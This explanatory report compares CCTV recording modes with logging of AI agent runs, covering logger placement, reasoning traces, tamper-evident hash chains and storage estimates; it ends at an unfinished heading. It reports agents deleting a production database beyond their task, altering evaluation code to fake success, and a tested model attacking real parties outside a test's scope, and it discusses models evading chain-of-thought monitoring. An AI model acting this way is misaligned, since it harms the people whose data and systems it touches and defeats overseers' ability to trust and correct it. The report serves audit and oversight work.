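# Continuous and Motion-Triggered Recording as a Model for Logging AI Agents

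## How CCTV recorders and AI agent logs work

A closed-circuit television (CCTV) recorder stores video from security cameras on a disk of limited size. Its owner can store everything a camera captures, as a bank might for its counter, or store video only when something moves, as a building manager might for a back corridor. Organisations that use AI agents face a similar choice. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal in many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. These steps produce text that somebody may later need to establish what the agent did. An organisation can record all of this text or, if storage is limited, record only when certain events occur.

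### The CCTV recorder

A camera built to the PAL television standard captures 25 frames (single pictures) per second. Most systems store fewer to save space, according to the *CCTV Operational Requirements Manual 2009*, written for the UK Home Office by Cohen, Gattuso and MacLennan-Brown (2009). Six to twelve frames per second is common, and one per second may be enough for a long corridor with no exits and little activity.

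An encoder then compresses the frames. Some encoders store an occasional full frame and only the differences for the frames in between. The encoder is in the recorder if the camera is analogue, while a network camera encodes its own pictures before sending them. Compression nearly always discards some detail permanently, so the recorded picture is usually worse than the live one.

The recorder saves the compressed video to a hard disk with the date and time, and often the camera's number and location. When the disk is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest video with the newest. Before digital recording, operators reused tapes in a similar way. A VHS tape held about 24 hours of time-lapse video, so an operator with 31 tapes could change the tape every day and reuse the oldest after a month. A disk doesn't need to be changed every day, so nobody handles each recording anymore, and video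 is erased unless someone deliberately saves it.

Operators preserve footage of an incident by exporting it to another medium before the recorder overwrites it. Some recorders also let them lock a sequence so that new video cannot replace it. In *Police requirements for CCTV systems* (2022), the UK government asks owners to have this locking feature because an investigator may not arrive for some days. It also asks that they be able to export the recorder's event log, which helps show that nobody has tampered with the footage.

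*Recovery and Acquisition of Video Evidence* (Cohen and MacLennan-Brown, 2022) describes what a police officer should do on reaching the recorder. The officer first compares its clock with a reliable one and writes down any difference, because a recorder with the wrong time can produce an unaltered file that still places a person in a shop an hour too early. The officer then finds the earliest video still on the disk to estimate how long footage of the incident will survive. Finally, the officer copies the video, in the recorder's own file format where possible, and this copy becomes the master that a court can examine.

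### Three recording modes

Continuous recording stores everything a camera captures, whether or not anything of interest happens. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a police custody suite with eight cameras, each storing twelve frames per second, 24 hours a day.

Scheduled recording saves footage only during set hours. In one example, a shop records from six cameras between 7pm and 7am, while it is closed, so that it has evidence if someone breaks in.

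Motion-triggered recording stores video only around moments when a detector reports a change in the scene. A motion detector is one kind of trigger, which is any rule or model that determines, moment by moment, whether to store a record. The manual's example is a seldom-used passage to a secure storage room, similar to the back corridor in the opening question. Nobody watches or records the passage until a detector picks up a person and the recorder starts.

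Owners choose motion-triggered recording to save space, but Cohen and colleagues warn that a flickering light can set off the detector repeatedly and fill the disk sooner than planned. A recorder that starts on motion also misses the seconds before the motion, unless it keeps recent video in a short-term buffer.

Owners can combine the modes, as the shop does by having motion and infrared sensors start its recorder within the scheduled hours. Triggered recording leaves gaps, and a gap could mean either that the room was empty or that the detector failed. This matters in a custody suite, where staff may have to prove that nobody entered at a particular time. For such cases, Cohen and colleagues suggest storing one frame per second at all times and switching to a higher rate while the trigger is active. The sparse frames then serve as evidence that the system was working and that nothing happened.

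### An agent's run

A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction to the last step. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how a run proceeds in Codex, a coding agent made by his employer, OpenAI. The agent program, ordinary software that engineers also call a harness or scaffold, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the agent program carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a message to the user without a tool call.

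Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a short example in its documentation for developers. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The run has six steps:

1. The agent runs the project's tests, and three fail.
2. It reads auth.ts.
3. It reads auth.test.ts, which contains the tests.
4. It edits auth.ts.
5. It runs the tests again, and all three pass.
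6. It reports that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass.

A step here is one tool call with its result, or the final answer. The six steps took four model calls because the model can request several tools in one output. It requested both files in one output, and the edit and the second test run in another. Software makers do not all use the same unit. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for the company's Copilot command-line agent, uses the turn, which is one model call and any tool calls that follow from it. The program writes a start event and an end event for each turn to a log file on the user's disk.

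Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a format for AI agent logs on behalf of the software company JFrog. Every log must include an identifier for the session, the name and version of the agent program, and a timeline of events, each with its own identifier, type and time. Each tool call produces one event before the tool runs, with the arguments, and another afterwards, with the result or fingerprints of the files involved. The two events share an identifier. In this format, the auth.ts run would produce at least twelve events: the user's request, five calls, five results and the closing report. There would be more if the log included the model's reasoning trace, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts or answers. Kainan and Hershman do not report on the format's use in practice.

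A six-step loop is very short. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with subordinate agents or several branches running at once. It divides the record into the inputs the agent received, the loop itself, and the outputs, which in a test include the grader's decision.

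### Where the logger sits

As with a camera, a logger's position determines what it can record. The three obvious places for a logger are in the agent program, at the company that runs the model, and at the tool.

Logging is usually done in the agent program, since every prompt, tool call and result in the loop starts there or passes through it. The Claude agent program, for example, writes a transcript of each session to the local disk. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a more thorough logger for research, an extension to the agent program that records the full context before each model call, the exact request to the model's provider, every tool call and any change to the files in the workspace. The extension, which is hidden from the agent, also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the same requested name can lead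 to different models over time.

Even the agent program does not have all the information. Bolin shows that in Codex, the program receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A log on the user's machine can therefore contain the summary and an unreadable string. The provider also controls the system message and the order of some parts of the prompt. Kirgis and colleagues note that instructions in agent tests come from the test, the agent program and the provider, so it can be difficult to work out exactly what the agent received.

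The provider could fill some of these gaps with its own log. By default, OpenAI generates logs to detect abuse of its service for programmers. These may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI normally keeps them for a limited time. But for some customers, under the arrangement described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company retains neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, so an investigator could not get them from the provider. Even when the provider's log does contain the text of a command and the output that the agent program sent back, it does not contain a direct observation of what the command did on the customer's machine.

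A log kept at the tool, by contrast, records what reached the tool and what the tool did, whichever model or agent program sent the request. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the organisation operating an agent generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while a tool's provider has only those that concern its own service. A flight-booking site can log a booking but not the searches elsewhere that led to it. For the auth.ts run, the operating system's log might show that the test command ran twice and one file changed, but not the request that connects these events.

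Developers can also place a proxy between the agent program and the model or its tools. The proxy relays whatever passes through it and keeps a copy. Kainan and Hershman point out that this works even if the agent program emits no events itself.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that most logging systems sit inside the agent's own software. It names four that capture activity from outside, at a tool, gateway or operating-system boundary. One of these, AgentSight, attaches probes to the operating system and the encryption software to record both the exchange with the model and its effects on the machine. Outside capture makes it difficult to match an event, such as a file change, with the agent and step that caused it. Only two of the systems cited in the review combine outside capture with detailed context from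 inside the agent's software.

### Live monitoring and later audit

In live monitoring, a person or program watches activity as it happens and may step in. For example, a CCTV operator who sees two people trying to get into a parked car calls security to intercept them and then calls the police. Attention limits how many screens an operator can watch. Cohen and colleagues cite a suggested maximum of 16, or fewer where the scenes are busy.

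The time to intervene in an agent's action is after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs. Anthropic lets developers attach hooks, which are pieces of code that run at set points in the loop. If a hook rejects a tool call, the tool does not run, and the model receives the rejection instead of a result. A hook could have rejected the edit in step 4 of the auth.ts run.

An audit is a later examination of records to establish what happened and whether it was allowed. It comes too late to stop the action, but it can answer questions that nobody had in mind during the run. For example, the closing report that all three tests pass would also be true if the agent had left the bug alone and rewritten auth.test.ts so that the tests checked nothing. An auditor can tell the two runs apart from the record of step 4, which includes the file name and the text of the edit. Kirgis and colleagues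 cite similar cases, in which agents altered the code that evaluated them so that it reported success.

Chan and colleagues treat real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures, although one detector can serve both. In the corridor example, the detector starts the recorder and alerts the control room. A monitor's decisions are also worth recording because, as Kainan and Hershman observe, a finished change to a program does not show whether a company's policy was in force while the agent was working on it.

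A system that works well for monitoring may still leave a poor record. Cohen and colleagues write that buyers of CCTV often give too little thought to later investigation, and discover that the recorded pictures are not good enough only when the police ask for the video. Agent logs can have similar omissions. When a Copilot run ends, the program always sends a live signal that the loop has stopped, but it does not save that signal to disk. It does save a separate event that marks the task as complete, but the model may never produce one, so the file from a normal run may contain no marker of completion.

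Recording for later audit is the subject from here on. Monitoring matters to it mainly because the same detectors can decide what to store.

### The parts side by side

This report compares CCTV with agent logs by pairing four parts of each. Each pairing relies on an assumption, which the following sections test against measurements and rules from both fields.

| CCTV recorder | Agent log | What the pairing assumes |
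|---|---|---|
| Frame: one stored picture | Step: one tool call with its result, or the final answer | Both records divide into comparable units |
| Motion: a change in the scene that starts the recording | Trigger: a rule or model that decides whether to store a record | Something detectable marks the moments that matter |
| Disk: holds video until it is full | Log store: the files or database that hold the steps | Space is what limits recording |
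| Overwriting: new video replaces the oldest | Deletion: software removes records after a set period | Age is a sound basis for choosing what to lose |

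## What each part of an agent's record can prove

Every frame from a CCTV camera is the same kind of evidence, a picture of whatever was in front of the lens. A single step in an agent's log can contain a person's request, the model's stated reason, a command and a database's reply, each from a different source. An auditor will need different parts of the record to investigate what happened, why it happened and who allowed it.

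### An agent deletes the wrong table

Suppose a food warehouse keeps the temperature readings from its cold stores in a database table called temp_readings. An employee asks an agent to delete the database's temporary data to free up space. The agent finds three tables whose names begin with "temp" and deletes them all. Two held leftovers from old imports, but the third was temp_readings, and the sensors were still adding to it. The agent then reports that it has removed three temporary tables.

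A full record of this run would have seven parts:

| Part of the record | What it contains in this run |
|---|---|
| Instructions and inputs | The employee's request, and standing instructions from the company |
| Model version and settings | The model's exact version, its settings and the tools it could use |
| Tool calls with arguments | A command to list the tables, and three commands to delete, each with a table's name |
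| Tool results | The list of tables with the time of the last write to each, and three confirmations |
| Changes to the database | The removal of three tables and all their rows |
| Permissions and approvals | A database account that can delete any table, and the employee's "yes" to the question "Delete 3 temporary tables?" |
| Reasoning trace | A note that the three names begin with "temp", so the tables must be temporary |

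A similar accident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a company that handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. Jer Crane, the founder, said this took nine seconds.

### What happened

The tool calls show what the agent tried to do only if the log includes their arguments. If the log showed just three calls to the database tool, an auditor could not tell which tables the agent deleted, or even that it deleted any. With the arguments, the auditor can read the command that names temp_readings.

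Even then, a tool call is only a request. The database might refuse it, or it might have effects not shown in its text. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because "wiping a volume deletes all backups", according to Railway's documentation, as quoted in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Someone who had only the agent's request and did not know this rule could have looked for backups that no longer existed.

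To establish the effect, the auditor needs a record from the database or file system itself. For the warehouse, this might give the time of the deletion, the account that made it and the number of rows lost. Without it, the company would know that the agent had asked for the deletion but not how much data to restore. PocketOS no longer knew who was collecting a vehicle or who had already paid. Hackread reports that its staff spent a weekend rebuilding the database from email logs and Stripe payment histories.

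Tool results also establish what the agent had learned before it acted. In the warehouse, the tool's list of tables included the time of the last write to each, and a sensor had written to temp_readings a minute earlier. The agent therefore had a warning and deleted the table anyway. If the tool had returned only the names, much of the fault would lie with the tool. An auditor needs the results to tell these two cases apart.

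All three deletions succeeded, so a logger that stored only errors would have kept nothing from this run. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* lists error-only logging as a common mistake because an investigator also needs the successful operations to reconstruct the sequence.

### Who allowed it

An agent can be technically able to do something that nobody has authorised. Crane complained that Railway's access tokens, which programs use to identify themselves, did not limit each holder to a particular role. A record of the token would show how the agent could delete the database, but not whether anybody had wanted it to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes the same distinction for code. An agent's credentials determine which files it can change, but do not show which changes the task permits.

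The instructions are the best evidence of what the task permitted. The employee asked only for the deletion of temporary data, which suggests that the agent went too far. But the company's standing instructions might have listed any table beginning with "temp" as safe to delete, in which case the person who wrote them made the mistake. Or the agent might have read a file where an attacker had planted an order to delete the table (prompt injection). The tool calls could be identical in all three cases, so an auditor needs everything the model received to tell them apart.

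For an approval, the log should include the text that the approver saw as well as the answer. The employee approved the deletion, but the question on the screen gave a number and no names. An entry that read "approved by employee, 14:06" would suggest a more informed decision than the employee made. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a user may have to approve an action from a summary that omits the affected accounts or later consequences.

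*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, counts approval decisions, requests to delegate work to another agent, and side effects such as database changes as actions in their own right. It argues that harm comes from a sequence of actions, so an auditor has to connect what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran.

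### Why it happened

The reasoning trace may be the only written record of the agent's reasons from the time of the action. The company needs those reasons to choose a remedy. If the agent took "temp" to mean "temporary", the company could rename the table. If the agent noticed the recent write but dismissed it as routine maintenance, renaming the table might not help, and blocking the deletion of any table in use would be better.

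Without a trace, an auditor can only infer why the agent acted. Wang and colleagues describe Watson, a tool that reconstructs possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help with debugging, but the agent never produced that reasoning. According to the survey, later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that the logger omitted during the run.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't help much. Crane did so, and recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent listed the specific safety rules it had violated. The agent wrote that list after the deletion, when asked to explain, so it is weak evidence of what the model had considered beforehand, though it may well be correct.

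A better check is to run the agent again, which is why the record should include the model's version and settings. The warehouse company could copy its database, rename temp_readings to cold_store_readings in the copy, and give the same model the same instructions. It would need to do this many times with each name, because a model's output varies from run to run. If the agent deleted the table far less often under the new name, the old name was probably a cause. If the record listed the model only as "Claude" or "GPT", the company might run this test on a model that behaves differently.

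Wang and colleagues found that most methods of log analysis infer the cause of a failure from the recorded run. This can identify a plausible cause but cannot show that changing it would have changed the outcome. One exception, DoVer, edits a suspect message, instruction or plan and then reruns the later stages. This works only where the actions can be repeated safely. In the warehouse case, the test would have to run on a copy because the original table is gone.

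### What logging tools capture

There is broad agreement that developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. Ideally, the traces should show how the agent divided its goal into smaller tasks, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. A rejected plan could be important in the warehouse if, for example, the agent had considered making a backup and decided against it.

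Wang and colleagues compare 16 studies of agent logging and sort what the logs contain into five categories: context, inputs and results, runtime metadata, reasoning, and permissions. The first three are common, but fewer systems record reasoning and permissions because a logger cannot simply copy them from the activity it observes. The model has to expose its reasoning, and software has to connect each permission to the action that depended on it.

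The survey's definitions are fairly strict. A log counts as recording inputs and results only if it includes their content, not just a timestamp and a status. To count as recording permission information, it must include the permission that determined whether the agent could act, not just the agent's name. But the definition of metadata covers times, delays, token use and cost, so a log could meet it without identifying which model ran. Changes to files and databases have no category of their own.

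AWS recommends seven standard fields for every entry: the time, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, type of operation, rationale and outcome. These fields would help an auditor find the warehouse deletion quickly. However, none of them is specifically for the table's name or the person who approved the deletion, so a developer who logged only these fields could omit both.

Shi and DiFranzo studied the broader problem of whether an outsider could follow an agent's action from the original permission to the repair of any damage. They examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One of the two researchers coded each document for functions such as traces, checks and recovery. A function counted as "present" only if the document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to recognise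 its role.

| Function | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 | 28 |

The traces in these documents were mostly used for debugging. They helped developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks, but they often lacked the information needed to hold an organisation to account. For example, a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, whether the message contained private data or who could retract it. The warehouse's developers could learn from the tool calls how the agent deleted the table, but its food safety manager would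 also want to know who had given the agent that power and who was responsible for restoring the readings.

Shi and DiFranzo do not recommend keeping everything, partly because of privacy. They suggest giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same record. Each view would include the same identifier for the action, so that a later explanation stays linked to the original event.

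No second person has finished independently coding the study's documents, and the sample is not representative because the documents were chosen for their technical detail. The counts also cover only public information, and a company may have a thorough approval log that it has never publicly described. Still, the research papers and the other documents showed the same imbalance when counted separately.

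### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A camera observes its subject from outside, but a reasoning trace comes from the system being examined, so it is more like a suspect's statement than footage. An auditor can use it but has to consider whether it is complete and whether the reasons in it are the real ones.

There are good reasons to keep an agent's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models that reason in human language give overseers an unusual opportunity, since a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They add that this monitoring, like every known method, misses some misbehaviour, and that changes in how developers build models could remove the opportunity.

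OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a way to study whether models can control what they write in their traces, and found that they were bad at it. This is fairly reassuring for audits, because a model that cannot control its trace will probably struggle to keep incriminating text out of it.

Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was less optimistic. It studied two warning signs. The first is how well a model can reason without writing anything down, since a model that doesn't need the trace may leave important steps out of it. The second is how well a model can control what it writes. The researchers found that models reason better without a trace when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architecture changes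 have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase control over the trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has reached a similar view. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and the institute warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. In its tests of unreleased models, the institute then tracked the properties that make agents easy to monitor. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of these properties are weakening, some of them faster than the institute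 had anticipated, according to the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

In one of its own tests, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) could examine the transcripts of those nine runs only because they had been stored.

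AISI's researchers also investigated by placing Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the original test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

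An auditor who read only the traces might have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake about where it was. Its answers to direct questions make that explanation much less convincing, although they do not establish the real cause. In the warehouse example, the trace similarly proves that before deleting temp_readings, the model wrote that the table was temporary. If the same model answers that the table stores live sensor readings when asked what it is for, the company should look for another explanation for the deletion.

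### Who can read the full trace

Some auditors will not have the full trace. Codex users, for example, receive only a summary and an encrypted block. But an organisation that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are available to download) on its own machines can save all the reasoning the model writes.

A summary is another author's account of the model's reasoning, so it can be accurate and still omit what the auditor most needs. For the warehouse run, it might read "identified three temporary tables for removal" even if the full trace showed that the model had noticed the recent write to temp_readings. A log should therefore label summaries as summaries. It should also keep the encrypted block, though an auditor would need OpenAI's help to read it.

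AWS offers a logging service that automatically captures the reasoning of agents on its own platform, but even a service like this can store only what the model's provider returns.

### Records that the agent cannot edit

The database's own log is closer to camera footage than anything the agent writes. When the agent deletes temp_readings, the database software runs the command and records it, regardless of what the agent later reports. An operating system can do the same for files and programs. AWS recommends keeping this kind of record alongside the agent's own trace, and its CloudTrail service logs the requests an agent makes to AWS's systems.

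The agent must not be able to change this log. If its account has full control of the machine, it could delete the log as easily as the table, much as a burglar might take the CCTV recorder. One precaution is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that the agent cannot access. Another is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter old ones.

Developers can also make changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice even a small change in the text produces a different fingerprint. For each new entry *e*ₙ, the logger calculates

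*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

so every fingerprint depends on the one before it. If somebody later edits or removes entry 40, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. A person with control of the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an independent party.

A hash chain protects only the entries that reach it. If the agent program never logs the deletion of temp_readings, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, identical to the one a run without the deletion would have produced. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses this argument to prove that no signature or hash chain over a company's own entries can establish that its agent did nothing wrong. It cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent program's log of its own actions. A hash chain over that log detected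 none of them, while a log kept outside the program exposed all 28.

The same work points out that a violation is easier to prove than compliance. One authentic record of the deletion, together with a complete record of the agent's permissions, is enough to show that the agent exceeded them. To show that it never did, an auditor needs independent records that would have captured any violation. Custody staff face a similar problem when they have to prove that nobody entered a room. They need a camera on every door, just as the auditor needs a log of every database account the agent could use.

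Outside records are also weaker than footage at showing who acted, because a database log shows only an account, while a picture may show a person's face. If the warehouse's agent used the employee's login, the deletion would appear in the log as the employee's. The company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account and recording on whose behalf it acts. The auditor can then check for any difference between the two clocks, as a police officer does with a CCTV recorder, and match the database's entry to the agent's tool call.

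## How much data there is to store

An organisation needs a trigger only if it cannot afford to keep everything, so it first needs to estimate how much data it produces. CCTV installers do this before they buy a disk. The same kind of estimate works for agents, but the result depends heavily on whether the record consists of text, pictures or the numbers inside the model.

### The CCTV formula

Cohen and colleagues give this formula for the disk space a recorder needs:

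GB = image size in kB × frames per second × cameras × hours per day × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000 × days

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds, and the 1,000,000 converts kilobytes to gigabytes. A typical image takes 5 to 50 kB after compression. The number of days is the retention period, which is how long the recorder keeps each picture before overwriting it, typically one to 31 days.

The custody suite described earlier has eight cameras, each storing twelve frames per second around the clock. If each frame takes 20 kB and the suite keeps its video for 31 days, it needs:

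20 × 12 × 8 × 24 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000 × 31 = 5,142 GB

That is about 166 GB a day. The shop that records from six cameras while it is closed needs only 160 GB for the same 31 days, because its frames are half the size and its sensors reduce the average frame rate to two per second.

The manual dates from 2009, and the UK government's page *Digital imaging, CCTV and video based evidence* (2024) calls it the "previous" one and directs readers to the National Archives for a copy. Its arithmetic still holds, but its typical image sizes may be out of date. A 1080p picture has about five times as many pixels as the manual's largest CIF format, so an owner should measure the image size on the actual recorder.

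Cohen and colleagues also work out the average frame rate for a camera that records at two speeds. It stores one frame per second until a detector fires, then twelve per second for three minutes. If the detector fires ten times a day, the camera spends 30 minutes at the higher rate and 23.5 hours at the lower one:

- 30 × 60 × 12 = 21,600 frames at the higher rate
- 1,410 × 60 × 1 = 84,600 frames at the lower rate

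The total is 106,200 frames a day, or about 1.2 per second. With cameras like this, the custody suite would need about 527 GB instead of 5,142 GB.

A real custody suite would probably save less, because ten short bursts of movement a day would be very few. If people moved about for twelve hours a day, the average would be 6.5 frames per second and the suite would need about 2,785 GB, more than half the original figure. Frames that show movement may also be larger than average, because an encoder that stores only the differences between frames has more to store when the scene changes.

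### The same estimate for agents

For agents, the equivalent formula is:

GB = runs per day × MB per run ÷ 1,000 × days

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. English text averages about four characters per token, and each character normally takes one byte, so 100,000 tokens take up roughly 0.4 MB. A company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day and kept the records for 31 days would need about 12.4 GB, which is less than the custody suite records in two hours.

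A camera produces frames at a fixed rate whether or not anybody is in the room, while an agent produces text only when it has a task. The two-speed camera reduces the custody suite's storage by 90% mainly by recording fewer frames of an empty room. An agent's log has no such idle periods, so an organisation that saves space by keeping fewer runs has to discard records of real work.

Bytes per run are also harder to predict than bytes per frame, because they depend on how the agent program saves its history.

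### What agent frameworks store

Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured what eight agent frameworks leave on disk. A framework is a library for building agent programs. One of the eight, InfiAgent, is the lead author's own. The benchmark, AgentFootprint, gives each run a fresh, isolated set of folders and compares their contents before and after the run. The 1,061 runs include replications with other models.

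In the main test, every framework used the same model, tools and tasks, and saved sessions with the settings described in its own documentation. In each task, the agent received ten documents of about 60 KB each and answered five questions about codes hidden in them. The instructions required it to reread some of the documents. Each framework ran ten tasks three times.

The researchers also scored how well someone could rebuild the conversation the model received at any given step from the stored data. A score of 0 means the framework stored nothing, 1 means it stored data without separating the model calls, 2 means the calls are separate but the tool results are incomplete, and 3 means the record is complete and exact.

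| Framework | MB stored per task | Correct answers | Reconstructability (0–3) | MB after storing repeated content once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 5.10 | 100% | 3 | 0.50 |
| AutoGen | 2.49 | 86% | 3 | 0.07 |
| InfiAgent | 2.12 | 100% | 3 | 0.36 |
| Agno | 1.15 | 99.3% | 3 | 0.06 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.93 | 100% | 3 | 0.09 |
| OpenAI Agents | 0.33 | 100% | 3 | 0.07 |
| CrewAI | 0.32 | 100% | 1 | 0.05 |
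| SmolAgents | 0 | 100% | 0 | – |

Among the frameworks that stored something and answered every question correctly, LangGraph stored 15.7 times as much data as CrewAI. But an auditor could not rebuild the conversation from CrewAI's data, so OpenAI Agents is a fairer comparison. It and LangGraph both score 3, and LangGraph still stored about 15 times as much.

Some of the extra data lets a developer restart an interrupted workflow or debug the program, but an auditor who only wants the conversation needs very little of it. When the researchers changed LangGraph and LlamaIndex to keep only the latest saved copy of the history, each needed about 0.31 MB per task and still scored 3.

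Because agents can also differ in how much they read, Yu and colleagues then replayed one scripted run, with 183 KB of tool results, through the seven frameworks that store data. LlamaIndex stored 188 KB and InfiAgent 1,254 KB, a 6.7-fold difference that came entirely from the software.

The researchers checked the scores of 3 by placing a proxy between the agent program and the model and recording 194 requests. They then rebuilt the conversation from the stored files alone, and it matched all 194. This is good evidence that a small log can be complete, but the score covers only the conversation. Three of the six frameworks that scored 3 keep the agent's standing instructions in the program's code rather than in the stored data. An auditor of the warehouse deletion would have to get those instructions elsewhere.

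Developers may not notice if their logs are inadequate, because the agent can do its job without them. When the researchers turned storage off in five of the frameworks, the agents answered about as accurately as before. Yu and colleagues compared 108 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, and found no detectable relation between the size of the published records and the agent's success. The records ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB per bug.

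### Why long runs can take so much space

LangGraph, AutoGen and LlamaIndex save the full message history again and again as the run proceeds. If each step adds *b* bytes and the program saves everything so far after each of *n* steps, the first copy takes *b* bytes, the second 2*b*, and so on. The total is:

*b* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *b* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose an agent reads a 2 KB status file 200 times. Logging each reading once takes 400 KB, while saving the full history after every reading takes about 40 MB.

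Yu and colleagues ran this test for 25, 50, 100 and 200 rounds. After 200 rounds, LangGraph had stored 323 MB, AutoGen 102 MB and LlamaIndex 56 MB. All three are higher than the 40 MB in the simple calculation, probably because the history also includes the agent's own messages and a framework can save more than once per round.

The researchers model storage as roughly proportional to the number of rounds raised to a power, α. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the storage if α is 1 and quadruples it if α is 2. The exponents were between 1.74 and 1.95 for the three frameworks and between 0.73 and 1.20 for the others. Extending these curves to runs of thousands of steps would be unreliable, because LangGraph's storage only about doubled between 100 and 200 rounds and the researchers do not claim that the exponents apply to other kinds of work.

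The growth comes from a choice about what to save, which developers can change. LlamaIndex needed 645 KB instead of 56 MB after 200 rounds when it kept only its newest copy.

The same problem can arise across tasks if an agent does them all in one session. In LangGraph, ten identical tasks took up 5.8 MB when each had its own session, but 95.2 MB when they shared one, because LangGraph saved the history of all the earlier tasks again during each new one.

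### Storing repeated content once

Developers can also remove the repetition after the run without losing any content, a method called lossless deduplication. Yu and colleagues wrote a program of about 300 lines that does this. It finds every piece of content longer than 1 KB in a framework's logs and databases and calculates its hash, the kind of fingerprint used in a hash chain. It stores one compressed copy of the content under that hash and leaves a short reference wherever the content appeared. To restore the log, the program replaces each reference with the original content.

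In 70 runs, this reduced the stored data by a factor of 4.8 (OpenAI Agents) to 32.7 (AutoGen). All 310 files passed the researchers' restoration tests, and every reconstructability score stayed the same. For most structured files, the tests compared contents rather than exact bytes, so a hash of the original file might not match the restored one. An organisation that uses hashes to detect tampering should therefore hash the entries rather than the files.

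Zstd, a standard compression program, could reduce LangGraph's 5.10 MB to about 0.04 MB, compared with 0.50 MB for deduplication. But an auditor would have to decompress the whole archive to read any of it, whereas software can fetch one piece of content at a time from a deduplicated log.

Deduplication does worse on LangGraph because its saved copies differ slightly from step to step, and even a small difference produces a new hash. The researchers suggest storing only the differences, as a video encoder does, but they did not build this.

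One drawback is that several runs may refer to the same stored content. If a company has to delete one run, its software must check that no other run refers to a piece of that content before erasing it.

### A real deployment

Yu and colleagues also measured a working system, built with InfiAgent, that prepares quotations for a supply-chain business. Half of its tasks stored less than 715 KB, but a tenth stored more than 81 MB. One task stored 131 MB, of which 79 MB was the framework's own logs and traces and only 2.6 MB was the finished work.

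With a distribution like this, the median is a poor guide to how much disk to buy, so the formula should use the average. The eight tasks examined took up 442 MB in total, or about 55 MB each on average, which is nearly 80 times the median.

The operator reported about 56 GB of stored data from roughly 1,000 rounds of work. At that rate, 10,000 rounds a day would produce 560 GB, more than three times as much as the custody suite. This is an extrapolation from one system, and a round is not necessarily a whole task. Still, it shows that agent logs can reach the size of video if nobody removes the repetition or the debugging data.

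### What text costs to keep

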